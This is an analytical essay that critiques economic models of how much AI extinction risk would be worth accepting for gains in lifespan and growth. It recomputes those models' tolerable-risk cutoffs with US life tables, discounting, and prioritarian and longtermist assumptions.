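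The current American figures in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) broadly agree. A life table shows how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each age if they faced one year's death rates all their lives. In this one, people in their late eighties die at ten times the rate of people in their early sixties, which implies that the death rate doubles about every 7.5 years. Before 60 it rises more slowly, doubling around every ten years (calculations).

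If death rates double every 7.5 years, halving them has the same effect on survival as being 7.5 years younger. A 40-year-old whose death rates are halved for life can expect to live about as many more years as a 32-year-old can today. Spiegelhalter's rule of thumb gives a similar figure, about seven years. The shift is slightly smaller among older people in Japan, where Shibuya, Kutsuna and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults*, found that doubling the death rate is like being about six years older for men and five for women.

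In the American table, 59.0% of newborns would reach 80 at 2024 death rates. Halving the death rate at every age turns each share of survivors into its square root, so 76.8% would reach 80. Life expectancy at birth, calculated by adding up the shares over all ages, rises from 79.0 years to 86.8. Remaining life expectancy at 40 rises from 41.0 years to 48.0.

Both figures would have doubled under a constant death rate. Without discounting, the cutoff for health alone is the added years divided by the new total. This is 50% with a constant death rate, but 9% at birth and 15% at age 40 with the life table (calculations).

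Demographers measure this difference with life table entropy, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age. As *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* explains, entropy is 1 if the death rate is the same at every age and 0 if everyone dies at the same age. It is now about 0.15 for Americans at birth. Without discounting, a 10% cut in death rates would therefore offset an extinction risk of about 1.5%, compared with 10% if the death rate were the same at every age (calculations).

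The population in Jones's example, where everyone lives for exactly the same number of years, has an entropy of 0, so no proportional cut in death rates would lengthen those lives. His 50% cutoff there comes from doubling the length of life directly.

### A doubled life means slower ageing

The published cutoffs hold only if "halving mortality" roughly doubles life expectancy. Jones says that his lower death rate means a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100, and calls this "a large change". But a reader may picture cures that halve deaths from cancer, heart disease and every other cause, which would add only seven or eight years.

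A gain on Jones's scale requires people to age more slowly. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, represent this by multiplying a person's age by a constant below 1. If the constant is 0.5 from birth, an 80-year-old has the health and death rate of a 40-year-old today. The next table uses the American life table to compare ageing at half speed from the age shown with halving the death rate at every age. The figures are undiscounted, and all except the years left at 2024 rates are calculations.

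| Age now | Years left at 2024 rates | Years left, death rates halved | Cutoff | Years left, ageing at half speed | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 79.0 | 86.8 | 9% | 141 | 44% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 48.0 | 15% | 68 | 39% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 20% | 36 | 34% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30% | 12 | 24% |

If AI halves the speed of ageing, the tolerable extinction risk for newborns is near the 50% given by the constant-rate model, and the tolerable risk stays well above that for halved death rates until late in life. The comparison is similar with Jones's net discount rate of 1%, at which his inputs give 25% for health alone. With halved death rates, the tolerable risk is then only 6% at birth and 12% at age 40, because most of the added years come at the end of life. With ageing at half speed, it is 27% and 30% (calculations). Jones's figures are therefore reasonable for an AI that halves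 the speed of ageing, but at least double the tolerable risk for one that only halves the chance of dying at each age.

Bostrom avoids this ambiguity by assuming that medicine restores people to youthful health and keeps their death rate constant. If AI made the same 97% cut in the death rate at every age but people went on ageing as they do now, a 40-year-old would have roughly 80 years left instead of 1,400, and the cutoff would be just under 50%. This is because a 97% cut is about five halvings, and each halving adds 7.5 years. The calculation assumes that death rates keep doubling at the same pace after 100. Shibuya and colleagues found a slower rise among Japanese men at those ages, which would make the gain larger.

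### How many people die while the world waits

A single death rate can match either people's remaining years of life or the number who die each year, but not both. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% matches an average of 40 remaining years, but in a world of about 8 billion people it implies roughly 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom puts the actual number at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or slightly less than 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is this low because most people alive today are at ages when few die.

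The go/no-go model without discounting counts only the remaining years of life, so its 97% cutoff doesn't change. The timing model's results do change, because it measures the harm of waiting by the number of people who die before the launch. With safety progress of 10% a year and a 1,400-year lifespan after success, a death rate of 2.5% gave a launch threshold of 18.6%. The actual death rate lowers the threshold to about 6%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less once we account for today's population aging and dying at a higher rate (calculations).

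This correction is larger than most of the variations that Bostrom tests. It favours waiting, and it differs by age. With each age group's current American death rate in the same formula, immediate launch is best for a 40-year-old only if the risk is below about 1%. The threshold is about 7% at age 60 and 30% at age 80 (calculations). For a 25-year-old it is close to zero, because Bostrom set the death rate after a successful launch at the level that healthy people of that age already have. A young adult therefore has almost nothing to gain in the next few years and can wait for a safer system.

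### Who gains most

Even if society must decide at once, the same AI presents a different trade-off for people of different ages. The table below shows the calculated cutoff for Americans at four ages if success adds 20 years to their remaining life, and if it gives all of them 1,400 years.

| Age now | Years left | 20 years added | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
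| 25 | 55.0 | 27% | 96.1% | 20% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 33% | 97.1% | 30% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 46% | 98.3% | 51% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 68% | 99.3% | 76% |

A 25-year-old risks losing 55 years of life to gain 20, while an 80-year-old risks losing only nine and so would accept a higher extinction risk. If the gain is 1,400 years, both losses are tiny by comparison, and the highest risks the two would accept are nearly equal. This happens only because the model values a year many centuries away as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, the gap between the youngest and the oldest is wider than it was for a gain of 20 years.

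The last column also shows that a constant death rate overstates how much risk a person in mid-life should accept. Bostrom's inputs, with 40 years left and 3% discounting, gave a cutoff of 44%. For a real 40-year-old, who has 41 years left, the cutoff is 30%. At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, 39% of people die within 20 years, but only about 8% of American 40-year-olds do. They have more to lose because they will very likely live through the near future, the years that discounting reduces least.

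Bostrom reaches the same ranking without calculating it by age. He argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. The old and the sick have little time left to lose and may not live to see a safer launch. People whose lives are bad now would gain more from the abundance he expects to follow.

For the old, this depends on the kind of medicine that AI brings. Rejuvenation would give an 80-year-old the death rate of a 20-year-old. A treatment that only slowed ageing would leave the 80-year-old's current death rate unchanged but make it rise more slowly. An 80-year-old would gain about three years from this, and a 40-year-old 27. In the earlier table, the cutoff for ageing at half speed therefore falls with age, from 44% at birth to 24% at 80. Scott and colleagues estimate that a given gain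 in life expectancy from slower ageing is worth more to older people, who will enjoy it sooner and are more likely to live to see it. But the same slowdown gives them far fewer extra years.

How much extinction risk a poor person can accept depends on how AI's benefits are shared. Suppose AI lengthens remaining life from 40 years to 60 and brings everyone to the same quality of life. Someone whose quality of life is now half that level can accept a risk of up to 67%, compared with 33% for someone already at that level. If AI instead improved everyone's quality of life by the same proportion, both could accept the same risk (calculations). Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside his question.

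He does consider whether poor people might have longer to live, since poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller when measured by the average years their present inhabitants have left, but the poor still have fewer years to lose. Similar differences exist within the United States. At age 40, non-Hispanic Black men have an average of 35.4 years left and Asian women have 48.5, so a gain of 20 years would justify an extinction risk of up to 36% for the men and 29% for the women (calculations).

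People may also prefer a different launch date when they consider others as well as themselves. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might prefer an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

### Priority for the worse off

The calculations so far count every year of life equally, whoever receives it. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the badly off are largely the people who would gain most from it.

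Suppose one person has 55 years left to live, another has 9.4, and success would add 20 years to each. If the planner weights their years equally, it accepts an extinction risk of up to 38%. If it gives the older person's years three times the weight, that limit rises to 49% (calculations).

This assumes that the older person is worse off, and Bostrom discusses several ways of judging that. The old have priority if being badly off means having few years left, but the young do if it means having lived few years so far. He finds the second view implausible and gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim merely for having lived less.

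He prefers to compare whole lifespans, which would give the two patients equal claims. He suggests that in rich countries, people of around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Most people are younger than that, so this measure would give the young less weight and make the best launch date earlier. He reaches no conclusion for poor countries, where many infants die.

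The argument relies on medical progress that Bostrom's main model leaves out. At unchanging 2024 death rates, an American newborn can expect to live to 79.0, a 40-year-old to 81.0 and an 80-year-old to 89.4, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of earlier ages. Without further progress, the old have the longest expected total lives, so giving priority to people with shorter expected lives would favour the young and a later launch. With rapid progress, the young would be better off, but the future without AI would also be better than the model assumes, which lowers the cutoff for everyone.

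### The "full cup" view

Bostrom distinguishes the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little, from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, but a full cup would still be about 70.

The full-cup view changes who has most at stake in a catastrophe. It holds that people past 70 have already had what matters, so they would lose little. The young would lose decades they can otherwise expect, and a prioritarian who held this view would give their interests extra weight. Bostrom accepts that the full-cup view would make the best launch date significantly later.

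With a constant death rate, this view still supported a risk of 36% for a 30-year-old. A life table gives a much lower figure. About 80% of American 30-year-olds will reach 70, and on average they will live 37.5 of the 40 years until then. Even an AI that prevented every death before 70 would therefore justify a risk of only 6%. A higher risk could be justified only if AI also made life better. If life became twice as good, the cutoff would be 53% (calculations).

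Bostrom replies that people object to the frailty of old age, not to the extra years. Among the elderly hospital patients he cites, the survivors who were asked again a year later were even less willing to accept a shorter life in exchange for better health. The people who would make medical decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

The best-known argument against a very long life supports his diagnosis. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts the 2014 essay "Why I Hope to Die at 75", in which the physician Ezekiel Emanuel argued that physical and mental decline after that age makes the remaining years a burden on people and their families. Because Emanuel's objection is to decline, a treatment that prevented decline would answer it.

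A treatment that only postponed death would not improve health the way slower ageing would. Scott and colleagues compare the two cases by estimating what people would pay for an additional year of life expectancy. At age 40, that year is worth about $334,000 if ageing slows and health improves with it, but about $199,000 if lifespan increases while health declines as fast as it does today. A model that counts every added year as equally good therefore depends on slower ageing both to extend life and to keep people healthy in the added years.

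## What grounds do the modellers give for the health gains they assume?

Jones and Bostrom both assume health gains that would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing, but neither derives the size of the gain from medical evidence. Jones picks a round number, and Bostrom assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of one age group.

### Jones's halving

Jones supports some of his inputs better than others. He bases growth without AI on 150 years of American history, and the value of a year of life on standard estimates of the value of a statistical life. He says only that some observers think 10% growth with AI is possible. He gives no source for the halved death rate, but he notes that people already use AI for protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images, and suggests that an AI capable of such rapid growth might also create cures for cancer and heart disease.

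These examples make some fall in the death rate plausible, but they are as consistent with a 5% cut as with a 50% cut. With a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, a 5% cut gives a calculated extinction-risk cutoff of 7.3%, compared with 29.0% for a 50% cut.

Jones doesn't present the halving of death rates as a forecast. He says he isn't trying to give an exact answer, because the answer depends on parameters that nobody can quantify precisely. He is less careful in his summary, where he gives cutoffs of 25–30% if AI "can also improve life expectancy" without repeating that this means doubling it.

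### Bostrom's 20-year-olds

Bostrom bases his figure of 1,400 years on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, for which he cites American life tables. He notes that most deaths at that age have external causes. His range of 0.05% to 0.08% a year works out to life expectancies between 1,250 and 2,000 years.

The life tables show how long people would live if they stayed as healthy as 20-year-olds, but not whether medicine could keep them that way. On that question, Bostrom cites earlier writing by Robert Freitas, Dario Amodei and himself. He describes treatments that would regrow the neurons Alzheimer's patients have lost, destroy every tumour cell without harming healthy ones, and restore worn joints and clogged arteries. He thinks such treatments become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guides the research.

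He calls the 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent deaths from causes other than ageing, and because he ignores more radical possibilities, such as copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups. Both reasons concern how long people would live once medicine had defeated ageing, and neither is evidence that medicine will defeat it.

The two uncertainties also have very different effects on the cutoff. If superintelligence halved the remaining deaths among the young as well, life expectancy would be 2,800 years, and the cutoff without discounting would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% (a calculation). If medicine failed to treat ageing and added only 20 years to life expectancy, the same cutoff would fall to 33.3%.

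### Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan

The best-known forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His basic prediction is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

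Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei extrapolates future lifespans from history. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75, so he considers another doubling, to 150, to be "on trend", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*.

Amodei repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, in a more explicitly conditional form. As PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports, he reasoned that if AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, and a century of biology would double the human lifespan, then a doubling in five to ten years is "not at all crazy". In a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he recalls his earlier hopes for enormous advances in biology and turns to the risks.

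The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the historical trend only weakly supports the second premise. Much of the 20th-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood, and each death prevented added decades to a life. Rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. Each halving of American death rates adds only seven or eight years, so reaching 150 that way would take nine or ten halvings, a cut of more than 99%. This assumes that death rates keep doubling with age at the same pace in extreme old age. Ageing at half speed from birth would raise life expectancy to about 141 years. A second doubling would therefore have to come mainly from slower ageing.

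If both premises are true, they also limit how much of the health gain can be attributed to AI. Amodei expects human biologists to make the same progress without AI, only later. Suppose the halving of the death rate that Jones assumes arrives after 5 years with AI and 50 years without it. If the initial death rate and the net discount rate are each 1%, a person can expect 65.1 discounted years with AI and 56.1 without it, so the cutoff for extinction risk, counting health gains alone, is 13.8%. If the halving arrives after 10 and 100 years instead, the cutoff is 17.9% (calculations). Both figures are well below the 25% that Jones's inputs gave.

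The forecast is also much more modest than Bostrom's assumption. By Bostrom's method of counting remaining years, people now alive would have about 117 years left if life expectancy at birth were 150. The now-or-never cutoff would then fall from 97% to 66% without discounting, and from 44% to 30% at a discount rate of 3%. If the planner could wait and safety improved by 10% a year, immediate launch would be best only if the risk were below 12.6%, rather than 18.6% (calculations).

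### A model in which AI brings only growth and risk

Growiec and Prettner leave out health gains, and their planner tolerates far less risk. They compare two futures. In one, people keep control of the main decisions and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. In their simplest version of the second future, the AI either kills everyone at once or serves human interests forever.

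With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover, the tolerable extinction risk depends almost entirely on risk aversion:

- At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.
- At 1, the planner accepts up to 45%.
- At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (One passage gives it as 0.0028%, but their table and their later discussion both give 0.28%.)
- At 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

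They also find that, at a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept an extinction that was sure to happen in exchange for the faster growth only if it were at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never choose the AI.

Growiec and Prettner's model includes the probability that humanity as a whole survives, but not an individual's chance of dying of ordinary causes. They come closest to a health gain when they discuss how AI might reduce other extinction risks by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament. They compare this reduction to Jones's lower death rate and accept that it would favour the gamble on AI whatever the other inputs are.

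The modellers give two reasons for not pursuing the possibility that AI could reduce other extinction risks. AI might instead increase those risks, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen. The risks are also small, since humanity would probably survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural threats.

The second reason doesn't apply to ordinary deaths. If humanity can expect to last 300,000 years, its yearly risk of extinction is about 0.0003%. In Jones's model, AI lowers each person's yearly risk of dying by half a percentage point, which works out to about 1,500 times that extinction risk. The two kinds of risk enter the formula in the same way, but the possible gain from reducing ordinary deaths is much larger. Growiec and Prettner come closer to recognizing this when they mention in their conclusions that the discount rate might fall towards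 zero if medicine greatly lengthened lives.

### How much the missing health gain explains

We can estimate the effect of a health gain by adding one to their formula. Suppose their 3% discount rate includes a 1% death rate, which AI halves. AI then lowers the combined rate from 3% to 2.5%, and at a risk aversion of 1.5 the tolerable extinction risk rises from 0.28% to 16.9%. If the 1% death rate is added to the 3% instead, the tolerable risk is about 13% (calculations).

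How they value life has a similarly large effect. In their utility function, a year of life is worth nothing when consumption equals 1, which they describe as the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on that scale. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 times at a risk aversion of 2. Jones's figure is 6 times. Because they value life so highly relative to goods, faster growth can justify almost no risk.

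The next table changes each assumption separately and then both together, keeping their discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. All figures below the first row are calculations.

| Change to Growiec and Prettner's model | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| AI halves a 1% death rate | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| A year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption | 15.8% | 7.8% |
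| Both | 30.3% | 23.3% |

At a risk aversion of 1.5, the missing health gain matters about as much as the high value of life, and at 2 it matters about twice as much. Growiec and Prettner call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. They vary growth, discounting and risk aversion widely, but they assume no health gain and a high value of life throughout. Their near-zero tolerance for extinction risk therefore doesn't follow from a risk aversion above 1 alone.

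### When longer lives justify spending on safety

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people should pay to make AI safer. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) studies the same question with a more conventional value of life.

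In this model, AI is coming whatever people decide, and they choose only how much to spend on reducing a one-time extinction risk. In the baseline, that risk is 1%, arrives after ten years, and can at most be halved. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person. He finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing about future generations.

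AI doesn't change the death rate in this model either. Longer lives enter only through the value of life, which Jones varies between $5 million and $15 million, choosing the upper figure partly because AI might lengthen lives. The best share of GDP is 8.3% at $5 million and 20.2% at $15 million. In a variant that gives some weight to future generations, he mentions that they may also live longer but leaves this out to be conservative.

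We can put his earlier assumption of a halved death rate into the later model. If the death rate and the discount rate are both 1%, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more. By our calculation, this raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 19%.

The same health gain is therefore a reason to accept more risk in the 2023 paper and a reason to spend money on reducing risk in the 2025 paper. In the 2023 paper, people can get longer lives only by taking the risk, whereas in the 2025 paper they will get them anyway if they survive, so they would lose more from extinction. These results are compatible because a planner could accept a 29% risk rather than do without AI for ever, and still spend a great deal to reduce that risk before going ahead.

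### Faster research and fewer deaths

Jones's examples and Amodei's main prediction are about the speed of research, but the models depend on how much death rates fall. Shimabukuro (2026) makes a similar distinction in a commentary written with the help of ChatGPT. He accepts that AI is speeding up work in areas such as protein modelling and vaccine design, but thinks clinical evidence doesn't yet support a doubled lifespan by about 2028–2033. His commentary is one person's reading of the field rather than a clinical study, so it can't settle how much death rates will fall.

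Even if a treatment halved the speed of ageing, researchers would need a long time to show that it worked, because its effect on death rates would build up gradually. If death rates normally double with every 7.5 years of age, a treated group would have only 11.5% fewer deaths than an untreated one over the first five years, and 23% fewer over ten. These figures ignore the slight shrinking of both groups as people die.

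Researchers could not tell from the five-year result alone whether a treatment had slowed ageing. A treatment that immediately lowered death rates by 11.5%, without slowing ageing, would prevent the same number of deaths over those five years. But it would add little more than one year of life for a 60-year-old, while ageing at half speed would add about 12 (calculations). Researchers would need longer trials or other measures of ageing. They would detect rejuvenation of the kind Bostrom assumes much sooner, because deaths among the treated patients would almost stop.

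A forecast that lifespans will double within five to ten years can therefore mean, at best, that the treatments will exist by then and early results will suggest they work. Nobody will yet have seen people live twice as long. A planner who had to decide about AI before then would know even less.

### Why one number is a poor summary

Jones and Bostrom each use a single death rate for a successful AI, although plausible values range from the current rate to almost zero. With Jones's inputs, the cutoff rises almost in a straight line with the cut in the death rate, so this uncertainty can be included by using the expected cut. A 20% chance of a halving should raise the cutoff about as much as a certain 10% cut.

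The calculation for health alone, with a death rate and a net discount rate of 1%, is:

- A certain 10% cut gives 1/0.019, or 52.6 discounted years, and a cutoff of 1 − 50/52.6 = 5.0%.
- A 20% chance of a halving gives 0.2 × 66.7 + 0.8 × 50, or 53.3 discounted years, and a cutoff of 1 − 50/53.3 = 6.3%.

With 10% growth added and a risk aversion of 2, the extinction-risk cutoffs are 9.7% and 10.9%. Someone who thinks the halving of death rates that Jones assumes has only a one-in-five chance of happening should accept roughly a third of the 29.0% risk he reports (calculations).

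The shortcut of treating an uncertain cut in the death rate as a certain cut of the same average size fails for Bostrom's inputs if the planner doesn't discount. A 20% chance of living 1,400 more years and an 80% chance of living the present 40 give an average of 312 years, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 87%. With a certain cut of the same average size, 19.4%, the planner would accept a risk of only up to 19.4%. The possible gain is so long that it raises the average greatly even when it is unlikely. A 3% chance of success would be enough to justify a 50% risk of extinction (calculations).

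These figures are based on the assumption that the danger is the same whether or not AI turns out to be good at medicine. But Jones writes in his introduction that the possibilities of great benefit and great danger "are correlated". If an AI is not capable enough to cure ageing, it may also be unable to kill everyone.

Suppose that only an AI powerful enough to deliver the cures can cause extinction, and that a weaker one changes nothing. The planner then gains or loses only if the AI is powerful, and in that case should accept a risk of extinction up to the usual cutoff. The highest overall risk it should accept is therefore that cutoff multiplied by the chance that the AI is powerful. The table shows the difference when that chance is 20%. All figures are calculated for health alone.

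| Health gain from the powerful AI | Discount rate | Overall cutoff if the danger is the same either way | Overall cutoff if only the powerful AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate halved (Jones) | 1% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 1,400 years (Bostrom) | 3% | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| 1,400 years (Bostrom) | 0% | 87.2% | 19.4% |

The connection between AI's health benefits and its danger hardly matters if death rates halve, as Jones assumes, but it lowers the tolerable risk by more than three quarters in Bostrom's undiscounted case. A modeller who is unsure what AI will do for medicine therefore needs to state both how likely each health gain is and how dangerous the AI would be in each case.

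## Can longer lives be traded against extinction one for one?

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He grants that rejecting this symmetry, as many people would, could lower the cutoffs, but he doesn't calculate by how much. The size of the change depends on what extinction destroys besides the lives of people now alive, and on whether AI would have improved those other things too.

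### When the two risks are equally bad

Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to treat a risk of extinction as worse than an equal risk of dying from other causes. A planner who counts future people can also find the two equally bad, but only if the number of births is proportional to the population, as Jones's working paper assumes. If 10% of people die today, every later generation is then 10% smaller, so total future welfare falls by 10%. A 10% chance of extinction reduces expected future welfare by the same amount.

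Suppose instead that the survivors have enough children to keep the number of births unchanged. Later generations are then as large as they would have been without the deaths, but extinction would still eliminate them. If the death rate and the rate of time preference are both 1%, people now alive account for half of all discounted welfare in a stable population. The certain death of 10% of them reduces the total by 5%, while a 10% chance of extinction reduces its expected value by 10%. If the rate of time preference is 0.1% instead, people now alive account for one eleventh of the total, and the 10% chance of extinction is eleven times as bad as the certain deaths (calculations).

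With births fixed and a time preference of 1%, the planner still accepts a 25% extinction risk in exchange for halving the death rate, because later generations live longer too. Refusing to trade longer lives against extinction one for one therefore lowers the highest risk the planner accepts only if extinction would destroy something that AI wouldn't have improved.

### A worked example with future people

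Let the lives of people now alive be worth 1 in total without AI and 2 with it. Let the lives of all future people be worth F, whether or not society adopts the AI. Extinction destroys both, so the planner compares 1 + F with (1 − δ)(2 + F), and the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − (1 + F)/(2 + F) = 1/(2 + F)

On the person-affecting view, F is zero and the cutoff is 50%. A total view adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so F can be large. The cutoff falls to 33% if F is 1, 8% if F is 10, and 1% if F is 100.

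These values of F don't require an especially long future. If the population stays constant, every year of life counts equally, and people now alive have 40 years left on average, F is 10 when humanity lasts another 440 years. The table also includes Bostrom's case, in which present lives become 35 times as long, and a case in which AI doubles the value of all lives. All the figures are calculations.

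| Value of the future (F) | Humanity's remaining time | Present lives doubled | Present lives 35 times as long | All lives doubled, present and future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not counted | 50% | 97.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 80 years | 33.3% | 94.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 440 years | 8.3% | 75.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 4,040 years | 1.0% | 25.2% | 50% |
| 7,500 | about 300,000 years | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50% |

The last column stays the same because AI doubles everything that extinction would destroy. Smaller improvements to the future also matter a great deal. If AI doubled present lives and made the future 10% better, the cutoff would be 15% at F = 10 and would approach 9.1% as F grew (calculations). For a planner who gives the future great weight, the cutoff depends almost entirely on how much AI improves the future, rather than on gains to people now alive.

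The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to giving the distant future that much weight. Almost nobody would accept devastating harm over the coming decades because someone had calculated enormous benefits over the next billion years, and the post attributes this to how poorly people predict such distant consequences. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to distrust the bottom row of the table, but a weaker one to ignore the next 400 years. In a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, habryka also argued that extinction is unusually predictable in one respect, because a country has no future if everyone in it is dead.

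### Why Jones's patient planner takes more risk

Longtermists, who think that effects on the distant future matter most, usually want humanity to take very few risks with its survival. Jones's patient planner, by contrast, accepts a risk of about 90% for a halved death rate because, as Jones explains, future generations "themselves benefit from living longer". This case resembles the last column of the table, where AI improves the future as well as the present. The usual longtermist argument fits the third column better, because it assumes that people now alive would gain from having AI soon, while later generations would do about as well if it were delayed.

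How longer lives compare with extinction depends partly on what medicine would achieve without AI. If medicine would never catch up, as Jones assumes, every later generation would live half as long without AI as with it. If other research would produce the same medicine in 50 years, AI would help only people who live before then, but extinction would still prevent all later generations from existing.

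The next table compares the two cases when the death rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, the number of births is fixed, and consumption does not increase. All figures are calculated.

| Time preference | Medicine never catches up | Catches up in 50 years, counting only people now alive | Catches up in 50 years, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.1% | 45.5% | 19.2% | 2.2% |

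A population of 100 with one birth a year shows where the 2.2% comes from. With AI, the future is worth (100 + 1,000)/0.006, or 183,333 discounted years of life. Without AI, the 50 years before medicine catches up are worth 4,877, and the time after that is worth 0.951 × 183,333, or 174,392. The total is 179,269, or 2.2% less than with AI.

Greater patience thus raises the cutoff if only AI can ever lengthen lives, but lowers it for a planner who counts everyone if AI just makes the gain arrive sooner. Two people who care equally about future generations can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether medicine would eventually lengthen lives without AI. Amodei's forecast supports the cautious conclusion, since it implies that later generations would get the same treatments anyway.

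### Losses beyond the deaths

Some people think extinction would be worse than the sum of all the lives it cut short or prevented. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe the intuition that extinction would also destroy human history and heritage, but they suggest that the past may be valuable only for the opportunities it gives to people alive today.

An extra loss of this kind enters the calculation the same way F does. Suppose the loss equals the value of all lives without AI, and AI wouldn't change it. If AI would double the value of all lives, the extinction-risk cutoff then falls from 50% to 33%. With Jones's inputs and a halved death rate, it falls from 25% to 14%, while Bostrom's undiscounted cutoff falls only from 97.1% to 94.4% (calculations).

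Even people who care only about those now alive might have to include such a loss, because many living people want humanity to continue. In a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out preferences like wanting the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but said they belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

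habryka proposed a test for whether people care about more than their own generation. Imagine that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. Nobody dies early, so a planner who counts only the welfare of existing people has little to object to. habryka expected practically any elected politician to call it a catastrophe, and pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

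Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such long-term projects than on amenities for the current population. He thinks concern for existing citizens describes governments' behaviour less badly than neutral concern for everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

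This evidence makes it doubtful that most people value the future at 100 times the present, but it doesn't show that they value it at zero. With Jones's inputs, the tolerable risk falls by nearly half even if the loss of the future counts only as much as the value of all lives without AI.

### What births can replace

Growiec and Prettner ask whether a risk of extinction makes people impatient in the same way as a risk of individual death. In their model, each person has a death rate m, humanity has a yearly chance M of extinction, and people discount the future only because of these two risks.

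A selfish individual gives each additional year of waiting a weight of

(1 − M)(1 − m)

The two risks are interchangeable here. Someone who cares about a whole dynasty, and values descendants' consumption as much as their own, also takes account of births at a yearly rate b:

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only 1 − M remains. For the dynasty, births then fully offset individual deaths, because descendants enjoy the consumption that the dead would have had, but births can't offset extinction, which leaves no descendants.

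If what matters is the survival of a person's genes (the "selfish gene" perspective), one birth only partly makes up for one death, because a child carries about half of a parent's genome. Growiec and Prettner represent this by raising 1 + b to a power α between 0 and 1.

This changes how much extinction risk a given cut in ordinary deaths can justify. Suppose AI halves a death rate of 1%, the discount rate is 1%, and people have fewer children so that the population stays constant. The selfish individual would accept an extinction risk of up to 25%. If we set α to 0.5 for illustration, the cutoff from the genetic perspective would be 16.7%. For the head of the dynasty, it would be zero (calculations).

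As in Jones's working paper, longer lives add nothing to the total if the population stays the same size. This result is a poor guide to the value of health, since people don't regard a year of a descendant's life as a perfect substitute for a year of their own. But it shows that the one-for-one exchange depends on how births respond. If the birth rate stays constant instead, the risk of death and the risk of extinction are interchangeable again.

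Growiec and Prettner conclude from this, paradoxically, that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction should become more impatient and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. With Jones's inputs, an additional extinction risk of 1% a year reduces a selfish individual's 50 discounted years to 33, so avoiding a one-time danger from AI is worth a third less. A measure that removed the yearly risk would restore the 50 years, which is a strong reason to adopt it (calculations). Growiec and Prettner accept this exception for measures that people believe will work. Their paradox therefore applies mainly to dangers that exist alongside a separate extinction risk that nobody expects to reduce.

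### The dispute over Bostrom's scope

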